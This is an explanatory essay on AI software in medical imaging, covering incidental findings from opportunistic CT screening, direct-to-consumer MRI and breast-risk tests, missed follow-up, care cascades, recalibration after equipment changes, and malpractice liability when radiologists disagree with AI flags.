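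UCLA Health says computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms cost more than $400 million a year, and that Medicare stopped paying separately for it in 2018, twenty years after the FDA approved it. Medicare now includes the fee in its payment for the mammogram, which a clinic receives whether or not it runs the software. In an editorial summarised by UCLA Health, Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee argue that Medicare should pay for newer AI only when it improves patients' outcomes. The MASAI trial gives today's mammogram software better evidence than CAD had. The calcium readers that qualify for billing code G0680 have no comparable evidence on heart attacks.

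### Tests sold without a referral

Some companies avoid insurers and sell directly to the public. Davenport (2026) reports in *Why More Medical Testing Doesn't Always Make Us Healthier* that more than 100,000 Americans have bought imaging tests this way. The best known is a whole-body MRI for people with no symptoms, the successor to the whole-body CT that American clinics sold around 2000.

AI has made these scans quicker and cheaper. An MRI scanner builds a picture from a long series of measurements, and cutting the series short makes the picture noisy. Software trained on pairs of quick and full-length scans can remove noise from the quick ones. The FDA cleared a program of this kind from the scanning company Ezra in 2023. After the health-testing company Function Health bought Ezra in 2025, it offered a 22-minute scan for $499, about a third of Ezra's earlier price. Lower prices lead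 more people to get tested, as lower risk does. The FDA's clearance covered the quality of the pictures and did not address whether healthy people should have the scans.

The sellers argue that most cancers have no recommended screening test, that MRI uses no radiation and that customers are adults spending their own money. Prenuvo, a competitor of Ezra, reported in 2025 that 41 of 1,011 people it had scanned had a biopsy and that 22 of them had cancer, which is a high yield for biopsies. But the company had no comparison group, so it can't say how many of the 22 are better off for knowing. Its customers may also have had more reason to worry than most people.

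Matthew Davenport, a radiologist at the University of Michigan, writes that no guideline, medical society or payer recommends whole-body MRI for the general public. The scans often find small masses in the thyroid or kidney. Many of these are cancer, he writes, but aggressive treatment doesn't help most people who have them. He accepts that the scan is much more likely to help people with a genetic syndrome that causes cancer, because their risk is much higher. Kwee and Kwee (2019) pooled 12 studies of whole-body MRI in 5,373 people without symptoms and found that about a third had a serious or unclear finding. Customers pay for the scan themselves, but insurers usually pay for the follow-up tests.

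A newer product, Clairity Breast, estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years from an existing mammogram, so it needs no scanner time. The FDA authorised it in 2025, and the testing company Everlywell sells it for $249 without a doctor's order (Schwitzer, 2026, *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction*). The test classes a woman's risk as average if her score is below 1.7%, intermediate from 1.7% to 3%, and high above 3%. Clairity says it trained the model on millions of mammograms matched with the women's outcomes over five years.

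The company argues that breast cancer often strikes women with no family history, whom the older questionnaires rate as low-risk. A woman with a high score can ask for more intensive screening or for drugs that lower her risk. Some evidence supports extra screening in selected women. In the Dutch DENSE trial, Bakker and colleagues (2019) offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts and a normal mammogram. The women offered MRI had half as many cancers between screening rounds as those who were not, 2.5 per 1,000 compared with 5.0. Of every 1,000 women who had the MRI, about 80 had a false positive. The researchers selected women by breast density, and nobody knows whether selecting them by an AI score would work as well.

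The family doctor Kenny Lin, whom Schwitzer quotes, says better prediction may not lead to better health. In trials, drugs such as tamoxifen reduced diagnoses of breast cancer but not deaths from it. Even among women with a high score of 3%, about 97 in 100 will not develop breast cancer within five years. Debra Monticciolo, who chairs the American College of Radiology's breast screening group, worries that women with low scores will think they can skip their mammograms. Gilbert Welch, who had earlier estimated the overdiagnosis from PSA testing, says a useful test would predict who is likely to die of breast cancer, since those are the women doctors could help.

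In late November 2026, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) included another program that, like Clairity's, predicts breast cancer risk up to five years ahead, but it uses the three-dimensional mammograms that many American clinics now take.

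## Who follows up a finding nobody asked for

A regulator checks whether an AI test is accurate and a payer sets a fee for the reading, but neither decides who acts on the result. That job customarily falls to the doctor who ordered the scan, who may work in an emergency department and never see the patient again. Researchers study this arrangement by surveying doctors about their views and auditing medical records to see what they do.

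### What doctors say they want

*Primary care provider perspectives on the value of opportunistic CT screening* (Eltorai, McKinney and colleagues, 2024) reports 71 responses to a questionnaire sent to American training programmes in internal and family medicine. The published abstract gives no response rate. About half of the respondents were in their first four years of practice, according to AuntMinnie's *Do PCPs trust the AI that flags opportunistic CT imaging results?*. So the percentages roughly indicate what young doctors in these programmes think, but are a poor guide to the views of family doctors in general.

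Of the 71 respondents, 95.8% had little or no familiarity with opportunistic CT screening, 78.9% thought it would need a radiologist's oversight, and 91.5% worried about added costs for patients. Nearly three-quarters were concerned about unknown liability. Most had little or no trust in AI, yet most said the results would probably change how they treated patients. They wanted every CT report to include heart-disease risk, liver scarring and bulges in the body's main artery, whatever the reason for the scan. These answers are consistent if someone they trust checks the software first.

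It is less clear that radiologists will do the checking. RSNA's *AI Tools Can Aid in Identifying Incidental Findings* summarises a similar survey of radiologists, without saying how many answered. About 68% already used AI, but only 52% were somewhat familiar with opportunistic screening. Most thought a radiologist should sign off the output and that it should go in a separate section of the report. When asked how long they would spend reviewing it, 28% said one to three minutes and 18% said no time.

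### How often the follow-up happens

Incidental findings were common before anyone ran software to look for them. Davenport (2023) estimates in *Incidental Findings and Low-Value Care* that 15–30% of all diagnostic imaging and 20–40% of CT scans contain at least one. In the US National Lung Screening Trial, radiologists reported a significant incidental finding in 8,954 of the 26,455 people who had CT, or 33.8%, according to AuntMinnie's *How should radiologists deal with incidental lung findings?*. Emphysema made up 43% of these findings, and masses or suspicious spots in organs such as the kidney and liver made up 7.4%.

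The rate of incidental findings depends heavily on which abnormalities are counted. *The FIND Program* (Zaki-Metias, MacLean and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of 2,000 patients who had a body CT at a Michigan hospital, 1,000 before the hospital began tracking findings and 1,000 a year afterwards. Only 7.6% had an incidental finding by the study's count, because it excluded lung nodules, which the hospital tracked separately, and minor abnormalities.

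| Audit | Who needed follow-up | Had it |
|---|---|---|
| Zaki-Metias and colleagues, before tracking | 52 patients | 16 (31%) |
| Zaki-Metias and colleagues, with tracking | 67 patients | 34 (51%) |
| *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT* | 34 scans with a direct recommendation | 18 (53%) |
| *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis* | 94 patients | 31 (33%) |
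| *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark* | About 43,000 patients | Fewer than 70% within a year |

Whether a finding gets followed up depends partly on how the report is worded. In *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT*, 18 of the 34 scans with an outright recommendation for breast imaging led to it, compared with none of the 20 where the radiologist called it optional. In *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, doctors did not act on 45 of the 94 recommendations, and some of the other patients declined further tests or died first. Most of these audits are small, and a hospital's records may not show a scan that the patient had elsewhere. But missed follow-up is also common for lung nodules in the United States, where 50–60% of patients with an incidental nodule don't get the follow-up that guidelines advise, according to *Real-world before-and-after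 evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis*. The young doctors in the survey expected to act on results, but in practice a large share of results are not followed up.

A missed follow-up often does no harm. *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, which covers the whole country from 2018 to 2022, reports that 3.6% of patients turned out to have lung cancer within a year of a nodule diagnosis. Patients who were alive and cancer-free 13 months after the diagnosis, without another CT, had a later risk below 1%. Perhaps their doctors had skipped the scan for patients who didn't need it.

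### What a cascade costs

In 2019, Ganguli and colleagues invited 991 American internists to answer questions about cascades of follow-up care after incidental findings. They used 376 answers, a response rate of 44.7%. Almost all of the doctors had seen such a cascade, and 77% had seen one lead to an invasive test. Cascades that found nothing useful were seen at least monthly by 31% of doctors, while 15% saw useful ones that often. Most (87%) said a cascade had harmed a patient of theirs, usually through anxiety, the burden of treatment or cost, and 16% reported physical harm. These figures rely on memory, and doctors probably remember cascades that went badly better than others.

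In *Downstream Mammary and Extramammary Cascade Services and Spending*, Ganguli, Keating and colleagues (2022) used insurance claims to match 9,208 American women who had a screening breast MRI with 9,208 similar women who had a mammogram. Over the next six months the MRI group had 17 more breast procedures and 3 more new breast diagnoses per 100 women. Their care after the scan cost $1,404 more per woman.

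A breast MRI also shows parts of the liver, lungs and chest that a mammogram doesn't, which makes it the closest thing in the study to opportunistic screening. The MRI group had about 20 more services per 100 women for conditions outside the breast. Most of these were visits to a doctor, and there was no clear increase in diagnoses. Women who have MRI might use more of every kind of care, so the researchers also counted knee X-rays, which a breast scan wouldn't lead to. They found almost identical rates in the two groups.

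Some cascades of follow-up care are small. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* followed 14,017 Medicare patients who had a routine test around their annual check-up. An ECG led to about six extra events per 100 patients and under $10 of extra spending per patient, and a thyroid test led to none. *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population* reports on about 230 people without symptoms who had a CT. Follow-up cost an average of 197 Swiss francs ($222) per scan, but one patient with a liver lesion accounted for more than three-quarters of the total.

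### Results without an owner

The Michigan hospital group began tracking lung nodules after it found 14 patients in one year with advanced lung cancer who had not had the recommended follow-up. The later audit suggests that follow-ups were being missed when one doctor handed over to another. Among emergency patients, completed follow-ups rose from 5 of 26 to 22 of 40 after nurses began chasing overdue scans. Follow-up did not improve among outpatients, whose own doctor had usually ordered the scan (9 of 15 before, 6 of 13 after), although these numbers are very small.

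Software can make the problem worse when a hospital runs a new program on scans that are months or years old, as Stanford researchers did in NOTIFY-1. By then the doctor who ordered the scan may have left, and the patient has no appointment where anyone could raise the result.

### More flags than a radiologist can check

A radiologist who reads 50 CTs a day and spends two minutes on the software's extra output for each would use 100 minutes a day this way. Two minutes is in the middle of the range that 28% of surveyed radiologists would accept. Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* that radiologists are so stretched that low-value work reduces the time available for other patients' scans and may lead to poorer readings.

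Whether an AI flag saves time depends on how it changes the work. RSNA describes a program that looks for unsuspected lung clots in cancer patients. It moved suspicious scans to the front of a backlog, which cut the time to diagnosis from days to about an hour. Radiologists still read every scan, so their workload didn't fall. In another study, a program showed its results in a small window on the radiologist's screen. Waits got slightly shorter, but accuracy didn't improve.

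A radiologist in a hurry may also accept what the software marks without checking it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* calls this automation bias and counts it among the main risks of working with AI. The sign-off that family doctors want would then add little to the software's output.

### Alerts that doctors stop acting on

The best evidence that doctors ignore frequent alerts comes from prescribing software. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety warnings and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of them.

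The evidence for scan-reading software is less direct. The panel that reviewed Carebot's flags at nine Czech hospitals rejected 95% of them, and a family doctor who received the same flags unfiltered would soon learn to expect false alarms. In the EAGLE trial, half of the flagged patients still had no heart scan, even though their doctors got reminder emails. But doctors also did not act on nearly half of the recommendations in the COVID-19 audit, which came from radiologists rather than software, so false alerts can't fully explain the missed follow-up.

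Doctors can normally stop ordering a test that wastes their time. In the survey by Ganguli and colleagues, 31% of those who had seen a fruitless cascade of follow-up care said it made them less likely to order the same test again. But when an AI reading runs automatically on every scan, a doctor who finds it unhelpful can only disregard it or ask the hospital to switch it off.

### Software that behaves differently after installation

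De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial mammogram program on past images from a British screening service. At the manufacturer's threshold, the software would have recalled 48% of women, against the service's actual rate of 5%. Adjusting the threshold to local images reduced this to 13%. A software update to the mammography machines then roughly tripled the recall rate, although the AI had not changed, so each version of the machines' software needed its own threshold.

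On CT, injected dye changes muscle readings as it does bone readings. Liu and Ge cite a study in which muscle measured 40 Hounsfield units before the injection, 51.5 shortly afterwards and 54.2 later in the same examination. Low values count as a warning sign, so a hospital that changed how long after the injection it scanned would flag a different number of people even if its patients were the same. Swelling, metal implants and a misidentified vertebra can also spoil the measurement. Liu and Ge want a person to review implausible results, which again takes a radiologist's time.

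### Who gets sued

Few courts have ruled on what happens when a doctor disagrees with AI, so researchers have turned to mock juries. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when software had caught the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient over the bleed and 78.7% over the cancer. Participants were less likely to side with the patient if the software had also missed the abnormality, or if the researchers told them how often the software was wrong.

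The same group published a second experiment in Nature Health in March 2026, which Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises. The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the software had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. Both versions had the same wrong conclusion and the same injury to the patient. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

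These people judged a short written story alone, without expert witnesses or fellow jurors, and most real malpractice cases settle out of court, so the size of the effect in a courtroom is uncertain. Its direction has some support from abroad. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment across countries because court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, decide who was at fault in some legal systems. They conclude that following the advice can protect a doctor.

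A radiologist who reads these studies has good reason to pass flags on. *Malpractice in Radiology*, a 2013 review, reported that American radiologists faced about 15 claims per 1,000 person-years for diagnostic errors and 0.4 for failing to recommend more imaging. Dismissing a flag that proves correct is much more like a diagnostic error, and the software keeps a record of the dismissal. A patient with an overdiagnosed cancer can seldom find that out, and so seldom has reason to sue. Waite and colleagues cite a study in which doctors ordered 38% of CTs in injured patients to protect themselves. Those scans changed the care of only 2.2% of the patients who had them.

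Reading twice would reduce the legal risk, but it takes time that radiologists say they don't have. The American Medical Association instead proposes dividing responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, in an October 2026 framework that also targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November, the association asked for laws to protect doctors when an AI product harms a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants developers to carry insurance and disclose how their products perform.

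I would not expect such a shield to reduce needless follow-up by much.

As described, it covers harm that the product causes. In the mock-jury cases, the product was right and the radiologist overruled it. A doctor who fears that situation would still order the extra scan.

### The harm of saying nothing

Advocates of opportunistic screening reply that leaving findings unreported also harms patients, and coronary calcium is their best example. In the National Lung Screening Trial, radiologists recorded it as a significant finding 2,432 times, or in at most 9% of the people scanned. When Hagopian and colleagues ran software on veterans' lung screening CTs, 38% had coronary calcium scores above 400. The veterans were probably in worse health, and the trial's radiologists may have seen calcium but not thought it worth recording. Still, a gap that wide suggests that a lot of heavy calcium went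 unmentioned in people for whom a statin might have prevented a heart attack. The 14 patients in Michigan are a harsher example, because a radiologist had recommended follow-up for them.

The argument is weaker for findings with no cheap, proven treatment. Davenport describes the effects of widespread thyroid cancer screening in South Korea. Between 1993 and 2011 the rate of diagnosis rose 15-fold, but deaths from the disease did not change. Thousands of people had their thyroid removed, an operation that can damage the nerve to the voice box and leaves patients on hormone tablets for life. Most of those patients would have been better off not being told about the cancer. After a public campaign in 2014 discouraged screening, thyroid operations fell by about 35%.

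### What the proposed remedies would fix

A hospital could set thresholds in advance for which scores go into a report, and decide what the doctor should do about them. Diagnostic stewardship, the practice of using evidence to decide when a test is worth doing, can still have an effect here. Waite and colleagues cite guidance on it that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published in 2025. Stewardship usually happens when a doctor orders a scan, because a colleague or software can question the request. An automatic reading has no order to question, so whoever sets the threshold makes the choice.

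A higher flagging threshold gives radiologists fewer flags to check and doctors fewer false alarms, but it misses some disease. Clear instructions also help. In a small trial cited by *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines*, 42 of 44 clinicians with a concise guideline followed the recommendations on lung nodules, compared with 29 of 41 without it. Ganguli and colleagues found that the remedy doctors favoured most was printing advice on next steps in the report (66.5%).

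Follow-up rules often rest on weak evidence. Between 5% and 25% of people over 40 without symptoms have a small pancreatic cyst of a common type, according to Davenport. About 0.7% of people with these cysts develop pancreatic cancer each year, and he thinks that figure is too high because it comes from studies of larger cysts. A rule that sent every cyst for repeat scans could put a quarter of the people scanned under surveillance. *Beyond Imaging Overuse* adds that a rule works only for the population it was written for. The mammogram study shows that a threshold also needs resetting whenever the equipment changes.

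Sending findings to a named service has the strongest evidence of any remedy, at least on whether follow-up happens. At Geisinger, an American health system, the wait between spotting a lung nodule and seeing a doctor fell from three months to nine days once a dedicated programme took over, according to *Incidental Pulmonary Nodule (IPN) Programs Working Together with Lung Cancer Screening*. *Development of a Pulmonary Nodule Service and Clinical Pathway* describes a service that reviewed 2,203 patients in six years and freed appointments in ordinary clinics. Liu and Ge describe a programme in which a radiologist verifies the bone-density measurement and a bone-health service arranges the DXA scan, but it has no long-term results yet.

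In the Michigan audit, about a third of completed follow-ups found something significant both before and after tracking began, so the extra scans were about as productive as the earlier ones. The hospital found 12 significant cases instead of 7. But a service that reliably completes follow-up will also do so for harmless findings, so it can do good only if the threshold for follow-up is sensible. It also needs enough scanners and specialists, or other patients will wait longer, as Mann and colleagues feared had happened during the Galleri trial.

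**Limits by age and life expectancy.** In the Danish data, 7% of patients with a nodule died within a year, about twice the share in whom doctors found lung cancer. Some died of the cancer, but many were evidently too ill for early detection to matter. An age limit is easy to apply because every scan includes the patient's date of birth. Life expectancy would be a better guide, but a doctor would have to apply it because software that reads only the image doesn't have the patient's history. Davenport wants guidelines to take more account of each patient's risk and of how aggressive the disease is. Either limit would reduce the number of flags, but neither would settle who is responsible for acting on the rest.

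**Consent or opt-out.** A hospital could ask patients for consent before it searches their scans for other diseases, or search by default and let them decline. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a law review note, proposes a milder rule that would require doctors to tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis. That rule would not let the man with the cough refuse a search of his kidneys. A consent requirement would, but someone in an emergency department is poorly placed to weigh the risk of overdiagnosing kidney cancer. An opt-out is more practical, as long as patients hear about it before the scan.

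Patients can also help catch findings that might otherwise be missed. Tsushima and Taketomi-Takahashi (2026), in *Closing the loop in radiology*, argue that letting people read their own reports online adds a layer of safety. Only 29 of the 53 countries in the World Health Organization's European region legally require this access. It would help most with results that nobody is responsible for following up, but mainly for people who open the report and understand it.

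*Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* calls for hospitals to keep a register of tumours found by chance. To be useful for AI tests, the register would have to include the flags that radiologists dismissed, the tests that followed, and any complications. The Michigan audit counted completed scans and significant findings, but not harms.

This is the only proposal that would let a hospital notice when its software starts to behave differently. A hospital that reads 2,000 scans a month and normally sends four patients for further tests would soon notice a rise to twelve. Rare harms are harder to count, so hospitals would have to pool their records. If one follow-up procedure in 1,000 caused a serious injury, a hospital doing 50 a year would expect to see one such injury every 20 years.
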